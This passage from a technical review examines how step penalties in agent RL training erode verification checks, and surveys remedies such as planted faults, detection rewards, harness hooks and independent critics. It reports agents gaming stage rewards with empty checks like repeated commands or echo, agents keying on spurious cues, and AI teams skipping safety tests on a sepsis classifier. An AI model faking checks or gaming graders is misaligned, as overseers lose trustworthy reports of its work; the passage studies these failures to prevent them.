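Here n is the number of steps the agent took and n* is the number in the annotator's shortest correct run. If a question needs only one call, a single confirmation lowers the score from 1 to 0. That loses as much reward as getting the answer wrong, because the correctness score also ranges from 0 to 1. Further calls don't lower the score, since it can't go below 0. The rule therefore discourages the first confirmation on a simple question more strongly than the tenth unnecessary call in a long run.

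The penalty probably did no serious damage on the assistant's own benchmark, since removing the score made task completion and tool errors slightly worse. If the penalty had eliminated many useful confirmations, removing the score should have improved both figures. But the benchmark has 500 questions, so the standard error for the 3-point difference in completion is about 2 points, and the test could miss a small effect in either direction.

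Liu didn't measure how many confirmations the agent stopped making or how many of those would have caught an error. An analysis of 200 failures found that 26% involved a missing call that the task required, mostly on questions where the next step depended on an earlier result. Some of these failures might be a side effect of the penalty, but we can't tell without the same analysis of an agent trained without the penalty.

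The results in use look very good, but they compare the new assistant with an older system made of several separate models:

| | Older system | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 62% | 91% |
| Tool errors | 38% | 14% |
| Regulatory violations | 12% | 0.8% |
| Typical response time | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Requests that advisers had to retry by hand | 28% | 9% |

The new assistant had a different design and went through three stages of training, so the efficiency score can't account for all of these changes. Liu attributes even the fall in tool use, from 4.2 rounds per question to 2.8, to new tools that combine several lookups in one call. Most of the drop in violations came from a later training stage that used compliance officers' judgements. The assistant gives its answers to a financial adviser, who may notice a mistake before it reaches a client. An agent that changes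 payment records by itself would not have that human check.

### A penalty measured against the cheapest success

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, provide a cleaner test of what a penalty does to tool use. They trained agents that research questions on the web, using a reward that multiplies three terms:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \times r_{\text{tool}} \times r_{\text{len}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns nothing however quickly the agent produces it. The second falls as the number of tool calls rises:

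$$r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{2e^{-\delta}}{1 + e^{-\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}$$

C is the number of calls in the run, and C_min is the smallest number in any successful run of the same group. The third term treats the length of the agent's text in the same way. If C_min is ten, making eleven calls multiplies the reward by 0.95, and making twenty multiplies it by 0.54.

A backup like check B would rarely survive this. Raising the success rate from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the expected reward by less than 1%, so one extra call breaks even only if the successful run with the fewest calls already used about 55. This calculation ignores the extra text, which would make the check even less worthwhile.

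The shortest successful run may have succeeded by luck. In the payment example, an agent that skips both checks still succeeds 90% of the time. If a group contains a successful run that skipped both checks, that run will usually set the standard, and the reward will count the checks in every other run as excess.

Xie, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with and without the efficiency terms. The first three numeric columns give the average number of tool calls per question.

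| Benchmark | Calls before reinforcement learning | Calls, correctness reward only | Calls, with efficiency terms | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, with efficiency terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 13.4 | 15.5 | 10.9 | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| BrowseComp | 65.5 | 74.1 | 47.2 | 33.9% | 32.8% |
| GAIA | 24.5 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 64.1% | 69.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.9 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 28.3% | 27.8% |

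The agent made more tool calls on all four benchmarks when it was rewarded only for correctness, and fewer on all four when the reward included the efficiency terms. The drop in tool use in these experiments therefore came from the efficiency penalty.

Most of the calls that disappeared probably contributed little. Compared with training on correctness alone, the efficiency terms cut tool calls by 21% to 37%, while accuracy fell by about a point or less on three benchmarks and rose on the fourth, GAIA. The rise is uncertain because GAIA has only 103 questions. The small losses on the other three could be due to chance or to the loss of some useful checks.

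When Xie and colleagues removed the requirement for a correct answer but kept the efficiency terms, the agent almost stopped using tools. On GAIA, it averaged 0.07 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 13.6%.

The tool counts don't separate checks from other searches. Xie and colleagues list "repetitive verifications of previously established facts" among the waste they want to remove, and their reward penalizes every call equally, including one that confirms the crucial fact in an answer. Some checking remained in one example, where the agent had to find a footnote in a dissertation and then two paintings named after the work it cited. The agent used 22 tool calls, compared with 288 for another research agent that reached the same answer, and still confirmed the title of the cited work and its own final calculation.

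## Changing rewards and training tasks so that checks keep their value

At a penalty of 0.02 per check, training removes check B from the payment agent because B adds only 0.009 to the success rate. A developer can change this by increasing the reward B adds in training or by lowering the penalty.

### Planting faults in training

The most direct way to raise B's value is to give it more errors to catch. Suppose check A fails in 20% of training runs, reporting no problem whatever the plan contains. A then misses 28% of errors instead of 10%, and B's value rises to 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.0252, which is more than the penalty.

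However, this protects B at A's expense. A now catches only 72% of errors, so it adds just 0.0072 when the agent also performs B. Training keeps B and drops A, and the agent again has only one check. To keep both, the developer has to plant faults that make both of them useful:

| Change to the training runs | Value of A alongside B | Value of B alongside A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.009 |
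| A fails silently in 20% of runs | 0.0072 | 0.0252 |
| A fails silently in 20% of runs, B in a different 20% | 0.0234 | 0.0234 |
| The agent makes an error in 30% of runs | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 2% of runs contain an error only A can catch, another 2% an error only B can catch | 0.0266 | 0.0266 |

The last option disturbs the fewest runs. Only A can catch an unwanted extra change to another record, because B queries just the record in the request, while a write that the database silently rejects can be caught only by B.

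The faults need to be silent. If the agent can see that A has crashed, it can learn to run B only then, when B is worth 0.09, and skip it whenever A appears to work.

Planting faults at these rates also isn't enough if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If every run performed A and half also performed B, about 87% of groups of eight would contain no failure, even with errors in 30% of runs. Runs with B would still score about 1.7 lower on average than runs without it, compared with 1.9 before. The developer would have to remove the division as well, or train only on groups that contain both successes and failures.

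Several experiments have planted faults while training agents. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tool-use examples to which they had added typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on a fault absent from training, in which the first tool call returned an error such as a timeout. Training on the faulty examples closed about 27% of the accuracy gap that remained after the same training on clean examples, and accuracy on clean tasks was about the same. *ReGRPO* (2026) constructs near misses, such as reading the wrong part of a receipt, and executes them so that the agent receives the real result. A stronger model then describes the error, the evidence for it and how to fix it.

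In both cases the agent learns to respond to a failure it can see. B has to find errors when nothing looks wrong, which is harder to teach. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a truncated result gives the agent no error message to reflect on.

Too many faults can also interfere with learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during training, with a probability of up to 10%, and then tested the agents without failures. Low failure rates hardly affected the success rate, but high ones lowered it noticeably.

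A developer can instead choose tasks that are impossible to get right without careful checking. In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles that require setting several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A single overlooked condition makes the answer wrong, so rechecking the list often helps. Average scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks rose by 4.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The only evidence that the habit of checking carried over is a few example solutions, so the improvement could have another cause.

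### Agents that recognise the planted faults

An agent might learn to recognise the planted faults instead of learning to check. For example, if the training software writes its faulty records with an unusual date format, the agent can learn to run B only when it sees that format. It would look careful in training but skip B on real records.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) showed that agents can pick up cues like this. They used GRPO to train an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web index number in front of every factual question. After training, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of elementary-school mathematics problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it.

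Tags that suggested programming did not similarly lead to unnecessary use of Python. The agent's accuracy had improved on the factual questions but not on the mathematics problems, and Yang and colleagues suggest that agents form these shortcuts only for tools they have learned to use well. If so, an agent that runs B well would be more likely to learn when the training software rewards running it.

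Their remedy, deducting 0.5 for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, removed the effect almost entirely. But they count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. By that standard, B is unnecessary in nearly every payment run, and the deduction is more than 50 times B's value. It would be safer to vary the planted faults and test the agent on kinds of fault absent from training.

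### Charging for failures or limiting them

The developer can also raise B's value by matching the penalty for each failure to the harm it would do in real use. If a wrong payment record loses 100 points instead of 1, B is worth 0.9 in training, provided that the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

This requires an estimate of the loss. Some developers may find it easier to say how many wrong records they can accept, which is the starting point for constrained reinforcement learning. It maximizes the expected reward R while keeping the expected cost C within a limit d:

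$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

For the payment agent, C would be 1 for a wrong record and 0 for a right one. The usual method subtracts ηC from the reward, so the multiplier η is the penalty for a wrong record. This penalty rises when the average of C is above the limit and falls when it is below. The agent can't make up for too many wrong records by saving steps, because the penalty keeps rising until the rate of wrong records comes down.

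Suppose the limit is 2 wrong records per 1,000 runs. Check A alone leaves 10, so η rises. Once η passes about 1.2, B is worth more than its penalty, and the agent performs it more often. The agent meets the limit when it performs B in about 89% of runs. A limit of 10 per 1,000 would not protect B, because A alone meets it. The agent could never meet a limit below 1 per 1,000 with these two checks, so η would rise indefinitely.

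GRPO can defeat this method too. If training subtracts ηC before dividing by the group's standard deviation, the division largely cancels η, just as it cancels a larger fixed charge. Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, identify this problem and solve it by standardizing the reward and the cost separately before combining them. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, does the same:

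$$\hat{A}_i = \hat{A}_i^{\,r} - \eta\,\hat{A}_i^{\,c}$$

The two terms on the right are run i's advantages for reward and for cost. Because η now multiplies an already standardized number, raising it does strengthen the update. But the step penalty is still part of the reward, so GRPO still magnifies it in groups where every run succeeds. If half of the runs in each group of eight perform B, η has to reach about 70 before B becomes more frequent. η can be set that high, but the developer shouldn't cap it at a value that merely looks reasonable.

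The method also depends on measuring the failure rate accurately. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of correct payment records as failures, the measured rate can never fall to 2 per 1,000, and η rises however careful the agent is. If the grader misses most wrong records, the limit has no effect. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes both this kind of bias and the cancellation of η in the training of models that process images and text. Its remedy keeps η in the advantage and corrects the grader's scores using a few hundred labelled responses. On held-out tests, 4.8% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO, and the rate was lower in every repeated training run.

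Neither a higher penalty nor a limit helps much when failures are rare in training, so the developer would also need to plant errors.

### Exempting checks, or allowing a budget

The simplest way to reduce the penalty on B is to exempt it. Its value of 0.009 is then enough to keep it, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the loss from a failure. But someone has to decide which steps count as checks. As with TrajEvolve, exempting all read-only steps would protect useless rereading but not a useful test that writes files.

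A budget avoids having to classify the steps. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 simulated services, including banking, email and shopping. Their reward penalizes tool calls only beyond a budget K:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = -0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\, n-K)}{K}, \qquad K = n^* + \lceil 0.5\,n^* \rceil$$

Here n is the number of calls the agent made and n* is the number in a reference solution. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. This term has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward.

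If changing the payment record takes one call, the budget is two calls, so the agent can also query the record without a deduction. With a flat budget of one call, the query would lower the total reward by 0.075, more than eight times B's value.

Even within the budget, the database query can reduce the total reward. Another part of the reward, with a weight of 0.2, is the share of the agent's calls that use tools named in the reference solution. If the reference contains only the payment change, adding the query halves that share and lowers the reward by 0.1. A developer who wants to protect checks therefore has to look for penalties in every part of the reward, or include the checks in the reference solution.

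Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with different versions of the efficiency term. BFCL Multi-Turn tests function calls over several turns, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and T-Eval tests separate tool-use skills.

| Efficiency term | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Flat budget, no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
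| No penalty on extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

The flat budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that some of the calls it discouraged were useful. The size of the effect is uncertain, because changing only the model that generated the training data lowered the same 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score by 6.4 points, almost as much as the 6.6-point drop from the flat budget. The team also didn't report how many of the extra calls were checks.

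A budget also can't ensure that agents use spare calls for checks. If an agent uses its spare call on a pointless search, it then incurs a penalty for running check B.

### Paying for checks, and the problem of empty ones

Some reward functions include a bonus for checking. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained small models on simulated versions of Atlassian's workplace programs Jira and Confluence. In one task, the agent creates an item in each program. It receives 0.05 for reading the relevant data before each change and another 0.05 for reading the result afterwards, but only if the change is valid. The reward falls by 0.05 for every call beyond six, which is just enough calls to make both changes and read before and after each.

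These bonuses have limited effect because the total reward is capped at 1. Filling in every field correctly earns 0.9 and completing both changes earns another 0.15, so an agent can reach the cap without reading anything. In the final behaviour that Vissa and colleagues describe for this task, the agent reads the existing data, makes both changes and stops without reading the results, which wouldn't raise its reward.

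In a simpler Jira task, correct fields earn a reward of at most 0.5. The trained agent averaged 1.00, so it must also have earned bonuses for other steps. Rewarding checks can evidently make agents perform them, at least on the 6 to 12 prompts per task used in training. The agents were not tested on new prompts.

Another of their rewards gave 0.25 for any tool call, up to a total of 1, with no deduction for extra calls. One run made the same kind of change nine times and still received the maximum.

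In the payment example, a bonus of 0.02 for "a check after the change" would cancel B's penalty and leave B with its value of 0.009. But if the agent could also earn the bonus with an empty check, such as printing "record verified", the penalty would be only 0.001 because the check is so short. The empty check would earn 0.019, compared with 0.009 for B, the real query. Training would replace B with the empty check, and the number of checks would look unchanged.

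In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of substitution in coding agents. They divided each run into stages, such as finding the fault and verifying the repair, and rewarded steps in stages that met their goals. A language model judged whether some of the goals were met, and agents learned to have those goals marked as met by rerunning the same test, rereading the same files or printing text with `echo`.

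To prevent this, they added automatic rules that detect repeated commands and commands that do nothing. Any step that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1 or lower, even if the run succeeds. Without the rules, a model trained for 30 steps made 66.8% more repeated commands than before training. It solved 49.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for a model trained with the rules. Both did better than the untrained model's 44.0%, so rewarding stages may have helped despite the empty checks. The rules stop only obvious empty checks, and they would miss a query for the wrong customer's record because it is neither a repeat nor a command that does nothing.

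Many agents don't need encouragement to check their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents working on command-line tasks. For each run, they identified the agent's first complete solution and used the official tests to see whether it was right. Agents went on to check the solution in 99.53% of these runs, but noticed only 61.43% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those. When a check found no problem, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time. A bonus for performing a check would have changed almost nothing about these agents, because they already checked nearly every solution, though poorly.

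### Paying for the ability to detect errors

A better bonus would depend on whether the check can find an error. The developer can measure this by running the check on results that are known to be wrong. For payments, the training software could make copies of the record, put a different mistake in each, and count how many of the mistakes B reports. B would catch about 90% of them, and the printed message would catch none. With a weight of 0.05, B would receive a bonus of 0.045, more than twice its penalty.

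B would also earn this reward in every run, whereas the outcome reward supports B only in the 9 runs per 1,000 where B changes the result. A reward for detection is therefore far less noisy and doesn't depend on how often the agent makes mistakes.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* applies this idea to coding agents, which write both a repair, called a patch, and a test for it. The procedure for each run is:

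1. The training software makes altered versions of the agent's patch, each with a small change such as a wrong boundary or value. Some come from fixed rules and some from another language model.
2. The project's hidden reference tests identify which of these versions are wrong. Wrong patches from other runs in the same group join the set.
3. The agent's test runs on every wrong patch. It detects one only if an assertion, a statement about what the result should be, fails. A crash doesn't count.
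4. The test earns a score for the share it detects, with a bonus of 0.5 for detecting all of them. It loses 0.5 if it accepts the agent's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one.

The deduction for rejecting correct patches matters because a test that always failed would detect every altered version. During the run, the agent sees some of the altered versions that its test missed and can revise its work up to three times. A correct patch earns 3 points and all other rewards total at most 2.6, so any correct run outscores any incorrect one.

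Training had two stages. In the first, a model with 30 billion parameters imitated about 5,000 earlier runs, with more weight on runs that produced correct patches and explored more possible locations for the fault. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The table gives results on 270 issues that neither stage used. Precision is the share of patches accepted by the agent's test that are correct.

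| Training | Issues solved | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Imitation only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning for correct patches | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| The same, plus the detection score | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, plus credit for individual assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Imitation accounts for 3.3 of the 11.1 points gained, and reinforcement learning for 7.8. Rewarding correct patches alone would have given 4.4 of those 7.8 points, which leaves 3.4 for everything to do with detecting errors. With 270 issues, that difference could be due to chance. The increase in precision is much larger and came almost entirely from rewarding detection.

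Reinforcement learning was less effective without the imitation stage, raising the share solved from 31.9% to only 35.9%. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* attributes this to the imitation stage having taught the model to try different repairs, so that more groups contained both right and wrong patches to compare.

Training also changed the tests. Before training, the typical test contained no assertions, so it couldn't reject a patch for giving the wrong result. Afterwards, it contained 11 assertions and was shorter. Using the trained model's tests to choose among the untrained model's patches raised the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5%, so better tests helped even without better patches.

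The ability to detect errors carried over only partly to unfamiliar ones. After training, the tests rejected 91% of wrong patches made with the rules used in training and 84% of those made with other rules. They rejected 74% of wrong patches that other systems had written naturally, up from 62% before reinforcement learning, so training on planted mistakes also improved detection of natural ones. But a developer who measured detection only on familiar mistakes would overestimate how well the tests detect others.

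Luo and colleagues use the agent's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The agent produces a solution, then a stronger model takes over the run, checks the solution, repairs it if necessary and checks again. The agent learns by imitating the stronger model's part of the runs that succeeded. Across three models, the share of command-line tasks completed rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. The method also did 4.5 to 8.6 points better than training the agent to imitate a stronger model on the whole task, perhaps because the agent saw checks of the kinds of mistakes it actually makes.

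Models can also be trained to judge their own answers as a separate task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this training made small models much better at detecting errors and reduced the tokens they needed per problem. Better checks can therefore also use fewer tokens, which makes them easier to keep under a step penalty.

### Sharing credit among substitutes

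Replacing leave-one-out credit with Shapley credit or the degree of responsibility raises B's average credit from 0.009 to 0.0495. That exceeds the 0.02 penalty, so credit sharing looks like another way to keep B.

Whether sharing credit between redundant checks preserves them depends on how training uses the credits. If the credits add up to the reward, as in Li, Lee and Bareinboim's method, the best policy stays the same. Training then still favours dropping one check, because sharing credit accurately can't make that check worth more than it adds.

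B survives only if training compares each check's own credit with its penalty and ignores the effect on the other check's credit. This gives B too much credit, and it does the same for useless duplicates. Suppose the agent rereads its plan several times and always misses the same errors. The rereadings share a credit of 0.09, so four of them get 0.0225 each and all survive a penalty of 0.02, even though three of them add nothing. This version also fails when errors are rare, because if the agent makes an error in one run in 10,000, B's share is only 0.00005.

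Sharing works better for choosing among the parts of a check. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* divides credit equally among the assertions that detect the same wrong patch, which is a Shapley division. An assertion that finds a mistake the others miss therefore earns more than one that repeats them. With equal credit for every assertion instead, the share of issues solved was 41.5% and precision was 38.0%. Shuffling the same credits at random gave 40.0% and 31.5%. The advantage in precision is fairly good evidence that it matters which assertions get the credit. But assertions carried no separate penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing protects a backup check from a per-step penalty.

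### What a developer needs to know

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | Effect on check B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant faults | Which errors occur in use, and which checks can catch them | Value rises to between 0.023 and 0.027 | The agent may recognise planted faults |
| Charge failures at their cost in use | The loss from a failure | Value rises to 0.9 if the loss is 100 | It has little effect if failures are rare in training |
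| Limit the failure rate | An acceptable rate, and how to measure it | Performed in 89% of runs at a limit of 2 per 1,000 | Errors in measurement change the result |
| Exempt checks | Which steps are checks | No penalty, so a value of 0.009 is enough | It protects useless checks as well |
| Allow a budget | How many steps a task needs | No penalty within the budget | Other steps can use up the budget |
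| Pay for checks | Which steps are checks | The bonus offsets the penalty | Empty checks earn the bonus |
| Pay for detection | Realistic examples of wrong results | Paid in every run | Real errors may differ from the examples |
| Share credit | What would happen with other combinations of steps | Credit of 0.0495, but the same best policy | It may keep duplicates or fail to keep B |

A company that handles payments probably knows the cost of a wrong record better than how often its agent will make one. The error rate also changes during training. If the agent improves until it makes errors in 1% of runs instead of 10%, B's value falls to 0.0009, and a developer who relies on the agent's own errors has to plant more faults to compensate. With a penalty of 100 points per failure, B would still be worth 0.09, so the penalty needs no adjustment in this case.

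Knowing the loss isn't enough to protect the currency check, C, if every training task uses the same currency, because charges, limits and shared credit all depend on failures that never happen in those tasks. The developer could give C some value by adding payments in a second currency or by testing C on records with the wrong currency, but would have to realise beforehand that the currency could be wrong.

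## Enforcing checks outside the trained model

A developer can also have the harness, the software that runs the agent's actions, perform a check at a fixed point in every run instead of relying on the model to choose it. Training changes the model's parameters but not the harness's code, so no credit rule or step penalty can make such a check less frequent. Commercial tools already support this. For example, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, describes hooks, which are commands that run at set points whether or not the model would have chosen to run them.

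For the payment agent, the harness could query the record after every change and show the agent any difference from the request. Check B would then happen in every run, however little credit it earned. The agent would still have to repair any error, but training encourages repair much more strongly than checking, because B changes the result in only 9 runs per 1,000, whereas repairing an error that B has reported usually turns a reward of 0 into 1.

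### Automatic tests for a coding agent

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues first tried a checking tool and reminders to use it, and the agent's testing fell anyway. A second model, which proposed changes to the harness during training, then moved the tests into the tool that the agent used to prepare its repair for submission. The new version works as follows:

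1. It scores the project's existing test files by how closely they match the change. A matching file name earns three points, a mention of an affected function or class earns two, and a matching folder earns one.
2. It runs up to two of the best-scoring files, with a limit of 25 seconds.
3. It returns the results, and a hook reminds the agent to look at any failures before submitting.

Tang, Tao and colleagues compared the new and old harnesses on 46 tasks, running each task four times per harness. If about half the runs passed, the relative rise of 6.3% amounts to about six more successes in 184 runs, which could easily be chance. The new harness also replaced an earlier reminder, so the tests may not account for the whole rise.

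Comparing the finished agents provides better evidence. For the second half of training, one agent kept the old harness and the other got the automatic tests, reworded reminders and a tool for restoring files. The second agent solved 2.6 percentage points more of the 1,442 benchmark tasks (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.3). But each agent was trained only once, and the interval doesn't cover differences between training runs.

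Tang, Tao and colleagues also took the added tools and hooks away from the finished agent, and gave them to an agent that had trained without them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three sets of software issues. Both agents had received written repair advice in training but not in these tests.

| Harness in training | Harness in the test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
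|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Plain | Full | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Changing during training | Plain | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| Changing during training | Full | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

The agent trained with the full harness scored 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points lower without it. It still scored slightly higher than the agent trained only on the plain harness, so these scores show no loss of ability from relying on the tools. The automatic tests can't account for the whole drop, because the full harness contains eight tools and five hooks, many of them for reading and editing files. The scores don't show whether the agent went back to running its own tests.

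The agent trained with the tools gained about 2.5 points more from them than the other agent did, probably because it had learned to use their results. This is a reason to enforce a check during training.

But enforcing one check can cause training to remove another. Suppose the harness performs B in every training run, and the agent incurs the 0.02 penalty for each check it performs itself. Check A now adds only 0.009 to the success rate, less than the penalty, so training removes it. The success rate is then 0.99, the same as if the agent had kept one of its own checks. The harness could perform both checks, or it could silently skip B in some training runs, which protects A in the same way as a planted fault.

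### Instructions, reminders, gates and critics

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of building checks into a harness, using seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. It groups the designs into four levels. The ranges give the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the designs at each level, and their cost as a multiple of the cost without the design.

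| Level | What the harness does | Terminal-Bench accuracy | SWE-bench Verified accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | Tells the agent at the start to check its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders | Tells it again while it works | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Completion gates | Sends it back to check when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for designs that reject the work |
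| Independent review | Has a separate model check the work and report to the agent | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The first three levels guarantee only that the agent is asked to check. Without reminders, agents on Terminal-Bench ran a recognizable check after 6% to 14% of their edits, before making another edit. After one kind of reminder, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. Some of those checks tested the wrong thing. For example, one agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked forbidden word changes in it.

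Independent review takes the decision away from the agent. A separate model, the critic, starts in a fresh conversation, but two of the four designs also show it the record of the agent's run. The critic runs its own tests in the same workspace but can't change the work, so the agent makes any repairs. In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and the agent's own checks passed. The critic tried a subtraction with a result below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original did not. The agent fixed the error and passed the official tests.

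The gains from independent review are fairly convincing because all four designs improved the average on both benchmarks. Differences of two or three points between designs could be due to chance. Review was also cheaper than repeatedly sending the agent back, partly because the critic was a less expensive model.

Forcing an agent to recheck its work can even make it fail. On a website deployment task, one agent published test content in response to a gate, never removed it, and failed. The same model passed without the gate. The payment example assumes that checks never make a correct result wrong, which is reasonable for a database query but less so for an agent that can change what it is checking.

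### Choosing checks by probability and consequence

Running every available check on every action costs time even when an error would do little harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a layer between the agent and its tools that decides how much checking each action needs. It can let the action proceed, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user to clarify, ask a person to approve it, or abstain. Where several options are available, it picks the one with the lowest total

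$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,p\,c + \lambda k_m + \mu q_m$$

where p is the estimated probability of an error and c is its consequence on a scale from 0 to 1. γ is the share of errors that remain after option m, k is the option's computing cost, and q is the burden it puts on people. The weights λ and μ convert these costs into the same units as harm. Whether an action is reversible determines which options are available. A sandbox is suitable for a reversible change, for example, but an irreversible transfer may need human approval.

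Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation without real agents. They assumed that verification removes 58% of errors, a sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. The table shows the share of 20-action runs with at least one seriously harmful error.

| Rule | Runs with serious harm | Computing cost per action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Verify every action | 15.5% | 1.00 | 0% |
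| Check the actions most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 0.49 | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest probability × consequence | 5.8% | 0.49 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.49 | 8.7% |

Taking the consequence into account roughly halved serious harm with the same amount of computing. When verification was its only option, CASEL did no better than verifying everything, so most of the benefit came from matching the type of check to the action. A simple ranking by probability times consequence prevented slightly more serious harm than CASEL but required 45% more human approvals. The main comparison didn't include clarification, though a separate test did, and no test included abstention.

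CASEL can also skip a useful backup. Suppose a payment change is irreversible and has the maximum consequence of 1. With the paper's nominal weights of 0.02 for computing and 0.015 for human effort, a 10% chance of error makes approval the best option, with a total of 0.058 compared with 0.1 for proceeding (lower is better). Once check A has cut the chance of error to 1%, the total is 0.01 for proceeding and 0.024 for verification, so CASEL lets the change proceed without verification. It would choose verification over proceeding only if the computing weight were below 0.0058. The weight has to reflect the real loss from a failure, as a step penalty in training must, but the developer can correct the weight without retraining the model.

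The simulated controller's estimates also affect safety. When it underestimated the likelihood of errors by half, serious harm under CASEL rose from 7.0% to 16.6% of runs. Underestimating the consequences by half raised it to 18.8%.

### Who checks in a team of agents

When several agents share a task, each may leave the final check to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built a classifier to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. No classifier could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

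The sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, than for the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely to run the assembled classifier on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to leave a problem to someone else.

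Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points.

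The safety lead was much less effective in a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. It raised the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, while the lead and the specification together raised it by 8.5 points.

Diffusion of responsibility also explains the sepsis results better than the recommender results. Testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage over teams in the sepsis task but only 16% in the recommender task. The 84% doesn't prove that missing checks caused the gap, because Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. They also didn't train the models on these tasks, so the difference between single agents and teams came from how the work was organized, not from a credit rule.

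A harness could guarantee that the missing test is done by running the assembled classifier on the labelled training records. An agent would still need the authority to act on the result, and the safety lead had that authority.

### Errors that an enforced check misses

A fixed check covers only the errors its designer foresaw. Check B, for example, misses unwanted changes to other customers' records. The automatic tests for the coding agent come from the project's existing files, which may not include a test for the new behaviour.

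*GameSWE* (2026) shows how many failures can go undetected when checks run in the wrong place. Its coding agents modified video games without being able to run them, and tested their work with syntax checks, text searches and imitations of the game. Of 617 unsuccessful attempts, 427 failed when the graders loaded them into the real game, and no check outside the game would have exposed those failures.

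A reviewing model may also have the same blind spots as the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when two models from one family examine code without an outside specification, together they may miss nearly as many errors as one of them alone. Results from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues fit this concern. One critic raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 56.8% to 62.7%, correcting about 14% of the failures. Adding a second copy of the same model as a critic raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, whereas correcting the same share of the remaining failures would have raised it by about 5. Shared blind spots could explain the smaller gain, but the remaining errors may also have been harder to find or repair.

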